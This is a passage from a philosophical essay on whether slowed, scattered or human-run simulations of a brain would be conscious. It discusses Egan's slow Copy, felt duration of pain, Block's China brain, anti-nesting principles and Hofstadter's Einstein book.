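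McFadden's objection doesn't depend on distance either. The engineers could leave every neuron in place and wrap each one in a thin shield that blocked electric fields, with small openings for the synapses. The cells would still be microns apart, but their fields could no longer merge, so McFadden should expect the person to lose consciousness or at least have a very different experience. Anyone who thinks the shielded brain would be conscious and the scattered one wouldn't needs a reason other than fields.

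## A complete copy run on a slow clock

Mile-long axles spread a brain out and also slow it down, so someone who doubts that the axle brain is conscious may doubt it only because it is so slow. A computer simulation lets us consider speed alone. Suppose a computer runs a complete replica of someone's brain, along with a simulated body and house, and an operator slows the computer down without changing the program or its inputs.

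In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham makes a software Copy of his brain and body that runs seventeen times slower than the original. The Copy wakes in a model of Durham's apartment, takes a shower and eats muesli, and none of it seems slow to him. The Copy would notice his slowness only if he could visit the real world through a robot and see people rush past in a blur.

We should ask separately whether a slow copy is conscious, how long its experience seems to it, and whether it can cope with the world outside the computer. Someone who says that speed matters to minds may be thinking of only one of these questions.

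### What the copy could notice

At a seventeenth of normal speed, the second hand on the copy's kitchen clock takes seventeen real seconds to move one place. The copy's heartbeat and any counting it does in its head slow by the same factor. If it boils an egg for four minutes by the kitchen clock, it will also count four minutes in its head. A uniformly slowed network goes through the same states in the same order (the scaling result for the axle brain), so the copy will remark that things have slowed down only if it would have said so at full speed.

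That shows only that the copy can't detect its own rate. If slowing it down removed its experience, it would still make the same remarks about eggs. A functionalist can adapt Chalmers's fading argument to argue that a copy that is conscious at full speed stays conscious when slowed. In this version, the operator lowers the rate a little at a time instead of replacing neurons. Anyone unconvinced by the original argument will be unconvinced by this one too. But they should say roughly at what rate the copy would start to lose experience, whether ten times slower or ten thousand, and nothing in the copy's organisation makes one rate special.

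If the copy is conscious, an hour in its house will probably feel like an hour. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) distinguishes judged duration, a belief about how much time has passed, from felt duration, how long an experience feels. He discusses two theories of felt duration. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips think it depends on how fast people's thoughts run compared with the events they perceive. This would explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Carla Merino-Rajme thinks experience comes in discrete frames, and that an event feels longer the more frames it takes up.

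When the copy and its house slow down together, the copy's thoughts keep pace with events, and each event takes up the same number of frames as at normal speed. Both theories therefore imply that nothing feels longer than usual.

### A world that doesn't wait

The real world doesn't slow down with the copy. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence. He compares two machines that run the same program, one of which is made of beer cans tied together with string and runs a million times slower. Only the fast machine can guide a body through the real world, so he says we may call that one a mind but not the slow one.

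Dennett thinks that what matters is an intelligence's speed relative to its surroundings. He doesn't think anything mysterious happens above a certain speed. An intelligence could slow down a hundredfold without losing anything if the events around it also happened a hundred times more slowly. A copy in a simulated house meets this condition.

A slow copy has trouble dealing with the world outside. Suppose Durham speaks through a microphone to his Copy, which runs seventeen times slower than he does. His three-second sentence reaches the Copy as a squeak that seems to last less than a fifth of a second, about four octaves too high. The Copy's three-second reply takes 51 seconds. Durham could record his sentences and play them back seventeen times more slowly, so a slow copy can still hold a conversation with a patient partner, but it would react too slowly to catch a real ball.

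Dennett suspected that engineers might be able to build only slow copies. If each neuron computes with its own molecules, a chip that simulates those molecules might not keep up with them, just as the supercomputers of the 1980s couldn't simulate the weather accurately in time to be useful. He admitted that this was speculative. If he was right, a copy could run the right program too slowly to control a robot.

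These points are about behaviour, and Dennett leaves the question of machine consciousness for later. He asks whether some patients with Parkinson's disease are demented or have normal brains that run very slowly, and he notes that the condition is crippling either way. But a patient who needs a minute to answer a question may be in pain for the whole minute, so failing to keep up with the world is poor evidence that someone has no experiences.

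### The fast traveller

Physics seems to offer a real case of a slowed brain that stays conscious. According to special relativity, a clock on a moving ship runs slow by the factor

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where *v* is the ship's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At 99.83 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 17. By clocks on earth, an astronaut on this ship takes seventeen seconds to think what she would have thought in one second at home, just as Durham's Copy does. Nobody expects her to lose consciousness, so perhaps the Copy's slowness is harmless too.

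But in the astronaut's own frame of reference, her neurons fire at their usual rate and the people on earth are slow. An object's proper time is the time an ideal clock travelling with it would record, and as Mogensen points out, all observers agree on how long a pain lasts by the sufferer's own clock. A second of the astronaut's thought takes one second of her proper time, but a second of the Copy's thought takes seventeen seconds by a watch lying on top of the computer. That watch measures the computer's proper time, so the Copy is slow even relative to the hardware it runs on.

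Someone who thinks that consciousness requires a minimum rate can therefore measure that rate in proper time, and the astronaut is then no counterexample. Her case is a counterexample to the cruder view that a system can't be conscious if its activity is too slow by an observer's clock. By her clock, everyone on earth runs seventeen times slower than normal, yet they are conscious. If the operator could slow the computer's atoms along with the program, the copy would be in her position. But the operator slows only the program, and the question is whether that difference matters.

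### Whether experience needs continuous time

Seth gives a reason to think that an algorithm's relation to physical time matters to experience. In an essay quoted at length in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026), he says that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps of an algorithm without changing the computation. A living brain can't wait like that, because its cells have to keep working against decay. He adds that experience flows and doesn't "stutter from one state to another".

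The point about decay is true of cells, but connecting it with experience requires a further premise. One reader of Gardels's article complained that it never says why such differences should stop a computer from being conscious. Seth argues that emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being alive come from the brain's predictions about the state of the body it regulates. This gives some support to a link between life and consciousness, but it doesn't support a minimum speed for consciousness. If some treatment slowed every process in a living brain, including its metabolism, the cells would still resist decay continuously. Seth's argument counts equally against a digital copy running at full speed and a slow one.

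Experience may also be less smooth than it seems. An experience of continuous flow needn't be continuous, just as an experience of a red patch needn't be red. Mogensen describes an experiment in which Michael Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways offsets. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled out in people's experience if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. With three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were closer together. This suggests that the brain collects visual information in separate windows of about 450 milliseconds and updates experience at the end of each. However, some researchers find the evidence for discrete experience unpersuasive, and neurons don't stop working between updates.

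The philosopher Alexander Pruss imagines a machine of perfectly rigid gears, in which one turn of a crank moves every gear at once. It could carry out a lifetime of a deterministic brain's computations in a single instant. All the results would come at the same time, even though some depend on others. Pruss concludes that either computational theories of mind are false or years of experience can occur in an instant of real time.

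Real gears and axles take time to pass on a turn, so Pruss's example requires a world with different physics. As a way out, he suggests that the order of causes inside the machine might amount to a time of its own. A computational functionalist could similarly say that, for the slow copy, breakfast comes before lunch because its states at breakfast help cause its states at lunch, however long the operator waits in between.

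### From slow steps to dust

Durham's experiments in *Permutation City* challenge this idea. According to the study guide SuperSummary, he first computes his Copy at coarser and coarser time intervals, then computes its states out of order, and finally scatters the work across thousands of processor clusters around the world and through time, but the Copy never notices a difference. This leads to the novel's dust theory. If the order and location of the states don't matter, perhaps nobody has to compute them at all, and a mind exists wherever events scattered through the universe happen to match its successive states.

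A computational functionalist can accept long gaps between states. If the computer stores a state, sits idle for a year and then computes the next one, the stored state still determines what comes next. The functionalist can also accept distant clusters, as long as they send each other their results.

Changing the order causes more trouble. Durham's computer jumps ten seconds ahead and then works backwards. *Dust*, a sceptical reader's essay on the novel, objects that nobody could calculate the final state, including its memories of the ten seconds, without first calculating the states that led to it. In *The Dust Theory*, Egan agrees that this is almost certainly impossible, but suggests that the computer could first work through the ten seconds in an unusual encoding and then produce the states in their ordinary form.

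That repair seems to spoil the experiment. If the encoding makes no difference to experience, the Copy lived through the ten seconds during the disguised run, which took place in the normal order. The states the computer later produces in reverse are more like a replay, since none of them brings about the next. If the encoding does make a difference, the Copy may remember ten seconds he never experienced. We can't learn which from his report, because his starting state already determines what he will remember. Egan says the experiments prove nothing.

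A functionalist can say that a process counts as a slowed run only if each state causes the next. In a slow run, changing one state would change those that follow, even if they follow a century later. In the dust, a volcanic eruption might match the Copy's first state and a traffic jam in another century might match his second, but the eruption has no effect on the traffic jam. *getting over dust theory*, a forum post, notes that nobody can interact with a mind scattered in this way. An operator can still interact with a copy that takes one step a century, by adding a message to its next input.

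Egan replies that causation is only correlation between states, but even then, one matching pair doesn't make a correlation. A falling barometer correlates with storms because it has come before many of them, whereas someone chose the eruption and the traffic jam because they fitted the Copy's story.

Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously either, though for a different reason. If every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would vastly outnumber those in an orderly universe like ours.

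### An hour of pain over a century

Suppose the copy burns its hand and is in pain for an hour of its own time, which the operator spreads over a century. The copy now runs about 877,000 times slower than normal, so a spike that would have lasted a millisecond takes almost fifteen minutes. If the copy is conscious, is its pain as bad as an hour of pain or a century of it?

Mogensen discusses a thought experiment that favours measuring pleasure and pain by felt duration rather than clock time. Tiny probes record all the activity in Simone's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her life at different speeds, in less than an hour on some runs and over decades on others. Many people naturally think that every run contains the same amount of pleasure and pain, because her life feels the same from the inside each time. If so, the amount must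 depend on felt duration, since the clock time differs between runs.

Mogensen asks what it means for experiences of different lengths to feel the same. To compare them, we have to pair the moments of one with those of the other. The runs differ at most moments if we pair them by the clock, and pairing them by felt time assumes that felt time is the right measure. If we count two experiences as feeling the same whenever there is some way of pairing their moments so that the subject can't tell the paired moments apart, then a constant pain lasting one second feels the same as one lasting two, since we can pair each moment *t* of the first with moment 2*t* of the second. But the two-second pain is surely worse.

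Mogensen's example shows that pairing the moments of two pains isn't enough to make them equally bad. But the two-second pain isn't a slowed version of the one-second pain. The mind takes in the same few milliseconds at a time in both cases, so the longer pain presumably involves twice as much mental activity. Someone who thinks the slow copy has only an hour's worth of pain can therefore agree that the two-second pain is worse.

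A second argument for the hour is that every run carries out the same computation, and the theory of Turing machines sets no duration for a step. Mogensen answers that experience takes place in time, so a model that leaves time out is incomplete. We can't conclude that clock time is irrelevant to pain from its absence in the model. Any other description of the brain that left out time would have the same gap.

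Mogensen also argues that felt duration seems unimportant once we have a theory of what it is. If it depends on the speed of thought, a pain is no worse just because the sufferer's thoughts are racing. If it depends on the number of frames, we need to know why dividing the same pain into more frames would make it worse. His best answer is that each frame might be a flash of consciousness followed by an unconscious gap. If a flash lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap lasts *y*, packing the flashes more closely could make the pain worse by a factor of at most 1 + *y*/*x*. But the pain would then be worse because it filled more clock time.

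Even by clock time, the copy's pain would fill only about an hour of the century if the copy feels nothing during the pauses between processing steps. A commenter on Mogensen's summary of the article, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, points out that lowering a processor's clock rate only lengthens these pauses and doesn't slow the signals inside the processor. Maudlin would presumably agree that the copy feels nothing during the pauses, since he thinks a toothache depends on physical activity.

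Mogensen also mentions the possibility that consciousness holds its content until the next update, as a liquid crystal screen holds a picture. On that view, the pain might fill the whole century. But if the computer froze mid-run, the copy would stay in pain until someone switched it off, which is hard to believe.

Another commenter asks what would follow if the flashes had no duration. Their total length would be zero however many there were, so we would have to count them instead, and the slow copy would have as many as a fast one. Mogensen calls this an interesting objection that he needs to think about more.

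Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* also counts moments, with an animal's rate of experience determining how many subjective moments of pain an event produces. In it, Jason Schukraft gives a 70 per cent chance that species differ in ways that matter morally, while Mogensen tentatively puts the chance at 10 to 30 per cent. Schukraft argues that we care about how intense a shock feels, not how strong the current was, and should treat duration the same way. Mogensen replies that the parallel is with caring about how long a burn hurts, not how long the hand touched the stove, and that a clock can measure how long a burn hurts.

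The reply about pauses doesn't apply to the axle brain, because its twists are always travelling and its cells are always changing. If engineers stretched its owner's hour of pain over a century, there would be no idle periods to subtract. On the clock-time view, this would make her pain about 877,000 times worse without changing anything she could notice. That seems very hard to accept, and it is the best reason to say she suffers for an hour. But Mogensen's challenge remains, because nobody has explained what felt duration is in a way that shows why it should matter more than clock time.

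## A population acting as the neurons of one brain

People can carry out a program's steps as well as a processor can. The Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich imagined them doing so in *The Game* (1961), a story he wrote under the pen name Dneprov. Professor Zarubin arranges 1,400 young mathematicians in rows in Lenin Stadium and gives them the rules of a "purely mathematical game". Each player receives a binary number from a neighbour, does a short calculation, such as cutting the number down to its first four digits, and passes the result on. None of the players knows what the game is for, and a bored student from Saratov slips away in the last hour.

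The next day Zarubin tells the players that they had acted as the parts of a Soviet computer, the Ural. Together they translated a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them knows, and the last word was garbled because somebody left early. Zarubin concludes that machines can't think, since the players did the machine's work without knowing what they were doing. Golovin, a delegate, objects that they were acting as neurons, and nobody claims that a single neuron has thoughts. Zarubin asks whether "machine superthoughts" filled the air during the game, and Golovin sits down.

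Golovin had the better argument. As with Leibniz's mill, failing to find thought in the parts is poor evidence that the whole has none. Zarubin also chose a program that suited his conclusion. It looks words up in a dictionary and applies rules of grammar, and a functionalist needn't say that such a program thinks, whether people or circuits run it.

The garbled word shows that the players depended on one another. If they had been reading numbers from a script, as in a replay, the student's departure would have left a gap, but her neighbours would have kept saying the right numbers. The game was also slow. The narrator handled about seventy numbers in three hours, or one every two and a half minutes. If the others kept the same pace, the stadium performed about nine steps a second.

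In a 1974 talk at MIT, the philosopher Lawrence Davis asked whether a system run by people could feel pain, rather than whether it could think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Dennett's summary of the talk. Davis imagined using telephone lines and offices full of staff to build a system that satisfied a functionalist theory of pain, whatever the theory's details. The system might be a giant robot with the staff inside. If the theory is true, the robot is in real pain whenever the staff carry out the right procedures. A functionalist can't object that the program is too simple, as one could to Zarubin, because the staff carry out whatever the functionalist says pain requires.

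### Block's homunculi-heads

Four years later Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, gave the idea its best-known form. His target was the view that each mental state is a state in a machine table. A machine table lists every state a system can be in and every input it can receive, and for each combination it gives the output and the next state. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

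| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer inserts a nickel | Give nothing, go to state 2 | Give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| Customer inserts a dime | Give a Coke, stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

State 2 amounts to five cents of credit. Each combination of state and input is a "square" of the table, so four little men could do the machine's work if each handled one square.

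Block then imagines a body that looks like the reader's from the outside but has a hollow head full of little men. Signals from the sense organs turn on lights inside the head, and a set of buttons drives the nerves that move the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state. One man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to "M" when the card reads "G" and light 17 is on. Each man carries out one rule, or square, of a table that describes the reader, so together they make the body behave as the reader would. Block calls such a system a homunculi-head.

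To make the case more realistic, Block replaces the little men with the people of China, who then numbered about a billion. Each citizen gets a two-way radio and one square. Satellites display the current state where everyone can see it, and radio links the nation to the artificial body. Block suggests running the system for an hour. He thinks that is long enough because the citizens would follow their rules whatever the input or current state, so the nation has the reader's organisation throughout.

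However, only one square applies at each step, so one citizen acts while everyone else watches the satellites. If each step takes a second, at least 999,996,400 of the billion citizens never act in an hour. Block's nation therefore has the same weakness as Maudlin's Olympia, which relied on idle copies of Klara for its alternative responses. A functionalist who accepts Kanai and Ma's condition can say that responses stored in idle citizens don't count, so the nation isn't conscious. This answer wouldn't work for a nation in which each person did the job of one neuron, because every citizen would be working at every step, even if only to work out that they shouldn't fire.

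Block expected readers to object that the nation would be too slow for anyone to converse or play bridge with it. He replies that we might meet intelligent beings who seem almost inanimate until we watch them in time-lapse films, and who can understand us only by watching us in slow motion. He calls it "crudely behavioristic" to treat time scale as all-important. In case he is wrong about that, he also offers the example of a homunculi-head that works at normal speed, which he considers possible even if the laws of nature forbid it.

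That fallback works against only some functionalists. If pain is identical to a functional state, nothing could be in that state without pain, even in a world with different laws. But Chalmers's claim covers only the actual laws of nature, so only the slow nation is relevant to it.

### What Block concludes

Block says there is "prima facie doubt", meaning doubt at first sight, about whether the nation has any mental states, and especially about whether it has qualia. He doesn't claim to have shown that it has no experience. If the nation could be in the functional state that corresponds to pain without feeling anything, pain could not be that state. Block calls this the Absent Qualia Argument.

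Block admits that such intuitions are notoriously unreliable, so he adds a principle. We shouldn't accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence unless we have a good reason to believe the doctrine, an independent reason to believe the consequence, or a way to explain the absurdity away. Functionalists therefore have the burden of proof, because their view implies that the nation could be conscious. They could meet it with a good independent argument for functionalism, which Chalmers later tried to supply with fading and dancing qualia. Someone who finds his arguments convincing has an answer to Block, even if the nation still seems absurd.

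How much doubt there is also depends on what the citizens copy. Block distinguishes functionalism based on common-sense beliefs about the mind from "psychofunctionalism", which relies on scientific psychology. A nation built to satisfy the common-sense version might process information quite differently from a person. A nation that satisfied every true psychological theory of a person would be a better candidate for a mind, and Block accepts that we would have good reason to say it had beliefs and memories. He still doubts that it would have qualia, because he thinks psychology may be unable to explain them.

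In Block's original thought experiment, each citizen carries out one square of a machine table, which specifies the response to one input in one state. People often retell it with one citizen for each neuron. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the citizens telephone one another in the pattern in which neurons fire. Block considers little men who each simulate a neuron only in an endnote, where he says that intuition "seems to founder" on the case. He thinks our intuitions respond partly to how different a system is from us inside, and a system with a person for each neuron is much more like a brain than one with a person for each square. So his original argument gives little support to confident claims that the neuron version isn't conscious.

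One objection is that it is no more plausible that a lump of grey tissue has experiences than that a group of little men does. Block answers that we know from our own case that brains can have qualia. He adds that we can't infer pain from a homunculi-head's screams, because its designers built it to scream when we would. But a cell-for-cell duplicate of a person would also scream by design, and few people would doubt that it was in pain. A designer's intentions may weaken the evidence from behaviour, but they don't settle whether the system feels anything.

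Block also asks what he should think if an X-ray showed that his own head was full of trained fleas. He can't decide whether he would still know that he was conscious. If he would, then at least one flea-head is conscious. But he says that merely supposing he is a flea-head doesn't show that flea-heads can be conscious. He draws a parallel with someone who doubts that there is a God, and so must also doubt that he himself is God.

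### Minds with minds inside them

The workers in these stories have experiences, whereas the axles and chips of the earlier cases presumably have none. This might explain why the nation seems so unlikely to be conscious, since the citizens' experiences seem to be all the experience there is. An anti-nesting principle is a rule that a conscious system cannot have other conscious systems as parts, or cannot contain them.

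Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that pain is a functional state. According to Block, the proposal required that a creature that feels pain can't be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation that lets a system feel pain. Putnam wanted to avoid saying that a swarm of bees feels pain as a single subject.

Block finds the condition hard to state properly. If it excludes only systems whose parts are all sentient, it doesn't exclude the homunculi-head, which has a mechanical body as well as little men. If it excludes every system with a sentient part, it implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites can't feel pain. The best version excludes systems whose sentient parts play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation, but Block has a counterexample to that too.

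He imagines a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and some people are smaller than our elementary particles. These people build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so that the ships behave like those particles. Huge fleets of ships make up what seem to be oxygen and carbon. Human colonists arrive, breathe the air and grow food in the soil without noticing anything odd. Bodies constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, so within a few years the colonists consist mostly of inhabited ships.

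Block thinks the colonists would still feel pain. The chemistry of their synapses works as before, and no neurological test would find a difference, even though their atoms would fall apart without the tiny crews. Block concludes that we can't doubt that the nation is conscious only because its parts are. He thinks it matters how the parts' mental lives contribute to the whole. The crews replace only the colonists' physics, while the citizens of China replace everything in the brain, including the way information moves through it.

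The story is another case of gradual replacement. A committed opponent of nesting could insist that the colonists slowly lost their experience by eating and breathing, but would need a reason to think so, and the colonists themselves would notice nothing wrong. Block also considers that we might distrust the homunculi-head because the little men are trying to imitate a person. He therefore supposes that the crews have the same aim, and says this makes little difference to his intuition.

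Block's less fanciful example is people who have had the fibres between their brain hemispheres surgically cut. Each hemisphere then seems to have the organisation of a sentient being, and people who have lost one hemisphere remain conscious. If both hemispheres are sentient while they are still connected, Putnam's condition implies that ordinary people feel no pain. But the evidence comes from separated hemispheres, and each may become a separate subject only after the cut.

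Integrated information theory makes that last suggestion precise. According to its exclusion postulate, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. An intact brain would normally have a higher Φ than either hemisphere, so there is one subject until the surgeon separates them. By the same rule, the nation of China probably wouldn't be conscious. Each citizen's brain is part of the nation, and its neurons affect one another far more densely than a billion people with radios do, so it would have a higher Φ than the nation.

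But suppose engineers added links between the citizens until the nation's Φ was slightly higher than that of any brain in it. Under the exclusion postulate, the nation would become conscious and its billion members would stop having experiences, although they might go on talking and working as before. One extra radio link could be enough, even one far from most of them. The postulate is less arbitrary than Putnam's condition because it belongs to a general theory of consciousness, but this consequence is at least as strange as a conscious nation.

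We can separate the effect of nesting from the nation's other odd features. Suppose a billion simple machines, working at a human pace, together run a slow replica of an animal's brain. People then replace the machines one at a time, sending exactly the messages the machines would have sent, at the same moments. An anti-nesting principle strict enough to exclude the nation implies that the replica's experience, if it had any, ends at some point during the replacement. If the workers learned to do their jobs while sleepwalking, the principle also implies that the experience would return once enough of them fell asleep.

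Chalmers's fading argument can apply here despite the slow speed, because each worker is as fast as the machine next to him. It gives a functionalist a good reason to reject strict anti-nesting principles. It won't persuade someone who thinks the machines were never conscious, but that person doesn't need an anti-nesting principle to deny that the workers form a conscious system.

### Supersquids, antheads and the United States

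Block's nation is imaginary, but Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should take seriously the possibility that a real nation is conscious. He introduces the argument with two imaginary species.

The Sirian supersquids do most of their thinking in their tentacles, which they can detach. A detached limb still takes part in the supersquid's thoughts by exchanging light signals with the rest of the animal. Light crosses a hundred metres of water in less than half a microsecond, so the separation needn't disrupt the timing. The supersquid is a living version of the scattered brain with cables, except that it evolved that way.

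The Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths, but their heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons. The insects' interactions produce conversation and other behaviour like ours. In a passage that Schwitzgebel reprinted in *Philosophy Phriday* (2017), the insects can move from one body to another and keep thinking on the way. After they settle into the new body, they remark on the "free and airy feeling" of being without a body.

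Schwitzgebel thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that such creatures are conscious. He calls the prejudice in favour of beings that come in one piece "contiguism". He argues that if a conscious being doesn't have to be in one piece, a materialist should also accept that a spatially distributed group could be conscious. The group needn't be very clever, since most materialists think that rabbits are conscious.

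The United States, with its people as some or all of its parts, then seems to meet the usual materialist criteria for consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, points out that its internal representations respond to its surroundings and that no outside user assigns them their meaning. It also produces complex language, including reports on itself and criticisms of itself, such as might be found in a census or a congressional inquiry.

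He calls his claim "conditional and gappy" and leaves materialists four responses. They could accept that the United States is conscious, reject materialism, look for a good reason to keep materialism while denying that the United States is conscious, or become more sceptical of this way of doing metaphysics.

His argument is easier to resist than Block's. Block's nation copies one person's functional organisation, so a functionalist who thinks that every replica is conscious has to accept that the nation has that person's experiences. The United States isn't a replica of anyone. It resembles a conscious being only under a loose description, on which a census and a person's awareness of her own headache both count as self-monitoring. A functionalist can accept that Block's nation is conscious and still say that a more detailed description would show the United States to be the wrong sort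 of system. But it is hard to find a description that excludes the United States without also excluding rabbits or supersquids.

The antheads are also weaker evidence about nesting than they may seem. If their insects have no experiences, the example doesn't show that a whole can be conscious when its parts are. If the insects do have experiences, an opponent of nesting can doubt that the antheads are conscious, though that would be hard to doubt while talking to one. Block's colonists are a better test because the ships' crews are people and the colonists are definitely conscious at the start.

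### Kammerer's reply

Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defends materialism by proposing an anti-nesting principle on which a group isn't conscious if it contains conscious members who stand in a certain functional relation to the whole group. This principle is narrower and more promising than one that denies consciousness to anything with a conscious part, since a pregnant woman needn't depend on the fetus for her own organisation in the way a nation depends on its citizens.

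Schwitzgebel explains in *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015) why a materialist might want such a rule. We ordinarily think that individual people are conscious and groups of people aren't. A materialist can keep this belief by finding a structural feature that every conscious individual has and every group lacks. If groups have all the relevant features, the remaining option is to say that something about nesting prevents them from being conscious.

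A year later Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, raised three concerns about the proposal. He isn't sure that it excludes all existing groups, though excluding them was a large part of its appeal. He also finds it ad hoc, and he thinks it wrongly makes a group's consciousness depend on details of how its individual members work inside.

The concern about the members' insides is the most serious. Suppose two nations exchange exactly the same messages and respond to the world in exactly the same way, but their citizens arrive at each message by different private thoughts. Kammerer's principle could imply that one nation is conscious and the other isn't. A biological theorist may not mind, because on such theories it matters how the parts work. It is more awkward for a functionalist, who ordinarily says that a part's internal workings matter only through what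 the part does. (A functionalist who describes systems in finer detail could count the citizens' thoughts as part of the organisation, but then the two nations were never functionally the same.)

The charge that Kammerer's principle is ad hoc is fair for now, but further work could answer it. Nobody has explained why a citizen's own experiences should prevent the messages she sends from contributing to someone else's. If somebody found an explanation, a principle like Kammerer's would follow from it and would no longer look like an exception made for nations.

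### Accepting a conscious nation, or asking for more detail

The simplest functionalist reply is to accept that Block's nation would be conscious, as Dennett did. On this view, the idea seems absurd because we imagine the citizens, who feel nothing unusual, and look for the pain among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole tried to show that this is misleading by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew when it received transmitters and when it fired. The neurons would find it hard to believe that their activity produced someone who understood English, since none of them did. They would be wrong, and the citizens of China could be wrong about their nation in the same way.

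Cole's example shows that the citizens' opinion is very weak evidence about whether the nation is conscious. It doesn't show that the nation is conscious, because the neurons in it still have whatever biological powers neurons have. A functionalist who accepts that the nation is conscious also has to accept that a billion people could put someone in agony for an hour without noticing that anyone suffered.

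Other replies dispute the number of people. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports an objection by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who argued that a machine table adequate to a mind would require at least 10^30,000,000 homunculi. That is roughly the number of states of 100 million parts that can each be on or off. The table grows quickly because it needs a separate square for every state of the whole system. Thirty on-off neurons already have 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion, which is more than the number of citizens in Block's example. Block could use a coarser table, but the coarser it gets, the more easily a functionalist can say that it leaves out something that matters.

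Giving each person a neuron would take far fewer people. A human brain would need about a hundred billion, so each person now alive would have to act as about a dozen neurons. Block's billion citizens would be enough for a rabbit's brain, which has about half a billion neurons.

The telephone version doesn't work as it stands. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, anyone whose phone rings calls everybody on a list, but a real neuron doesn't fire at every signal. If each list had 7,000 names, the first citizen's calls would lead to 49 million more in the second round and 343 billion in the third. Almost the whole country would soon be calling without pause, which would resemble a seizure more than thinking.

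Telephoning would also ruin the timing. A neuron's signal reaches all its targets within milliseconds, but at ten seconds a call, a citizen would need more than nineteen hours to get through a list of 7,000 names. Even if the citizens' thinking slowed to match the first call on the list, the later calls would arrive far too late, and the nation would have the same partial slowdown as a brain with axles on only some of its connections.

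Radio can solve this if the nation works in rounds, each representing one millisecond of brain activity. In each round, every citizen adds up the signals from the previous round, allows for the delay and strength of each connection, and broadcasts a signal if the total passes a threshold. If a neuron has 7,000 inputs that each fire five times a second, about 35 signals will reach each citizen per round. A minute seems a reasonable time to look up the numbers and add them.

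The nation would then run 60,000 times too slowly, and Block's hour would cover 60 milliseconds of the brain's activity. At ten metres per second, a signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel from a toe to the head. If the original person had just stubbed her toe, the nation would have to work for two and a half hours before the signal arrived. The intuition that the nation feels no pain during Block's hour may therefore be correct for a reason unrelated to functionalism.

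Running the nation for longer would allow time for pain, but a functionalist could still ask for more detail, such as changes in the strength of synapses. Assigning one person to each synapse would require about 700 trillion people. Yet adding people doesn't make the system seem any more conscious, so someone who rejects Block's nation for lack of detail still has to say whether the more detailed one would be conscious. If they think it would be, they have accepted Block's consequence for a larger and better-trained population.

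A functionalist could instead require the right kind of mechanism. *China brain*, a blog essay, attributes this approach to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who ties the functional roles of mental states to the physical brain mechanisms that carry them out. On this view, the right abstract pattern isn't enough for consciousness, so a nation that passes radio messages isn't automatically conscious. This avoids Block's objection by giving up computational functionalism. It also leaves open which features of the brain's mechanism are necessary. If they are speed and dense connections, a nation of faster people with better radios might still be conscious.

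## One person computing a brain by hand

One person could do all the same sums as a nation of workers, one at a time, but would take longer. Alan Turing described such a person in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, written when hardly any electronic computers existed. He wrote that a man following a written set of rules can produce the effect of a computing machine, and he called the man and his instructions together a "paper machine". With a pencil, a rubber, strict discipline and enough time and paper, the man can carry out any program that a digital computer can.

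Turing acted as a paper machine himself in 1952, when he played chess against his colleague Alick Glennie by working out each move from a written program. A move took him about half an hour, and the program lost.

The worker has to be disciplined because she mustn't contribute her own ideas. Schweizer allows her only very elementary operations on symbols. If Turing had spotted a better move and played it, the game would no longer have tested the program. Someone who computes a brain has to be equally strict. If she guesses that the simulated person would laugh and writes that down to save time, the laugh comes from her understanding of people.

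### Einstein's brain in a book

Douglas Hofstadter applied the idea to a particular brain in "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", a dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise published with a commentary in *The Mind's I* (Hofstadter and Dennett, 1981). The Tortoise imagines an enormous book that records Einstein's brain as it was when he died, with a page for each neuron. The numbers on each page give the stimulation the neuron needs to fire, the other neurons it connects to and the strength of each connection. Other numbers determine how the page changes with use, so that the book can learn.

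A conversation with the book goes roughly like this:

1. Achilles says a word and uses a table to convert its sound into firings of the cells that carry signals from the ear.
2. He turns to the pages for those cells, finds which neurons they connect to and adds the right amount to each of those neurons' totals.
3. When a total passes its threshold, he records that the neuron has fired, updates the numbers on its page and follows its connections in turn.
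4. When he reaches the neurons that control the mouth and throat, he uses a second table to convert their firings into sounds.

Suppose page 5,012 has a threshold of 15 and a running total of 9, and two neurons with connection strengths of 4 and 3 have just fired. The total rises to 16, so Achilles records a firing, resets the total to zero and turns to the pages listed on page 5,012.

Achilles isn't the speaker, even though he works out the sounds. He could use the book to answer a German question in German even if he knew only Greek, and if the Tortoise took over halfway through a sentence, it would end the same way. The replies depend on numbers that came from Einstein, including those that store his memories. The closed book isn't the speaker either, since nothing in it is changing.

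The dialogue favours the view that Achilles is talking with Einstein and merely supplies the processing. A more cautious answer is that the speaker, if there is one, is somebody with Einstein's memories. If two readers held different conversations using two copies of the book, the resulting speakers would remember different things, so they couldn't both be the man who died in 1955. Either answer identifies whose memories and opinions the words express, but an unconscious replica would give the same replies, so we still don't know whether anyone is having an experience.

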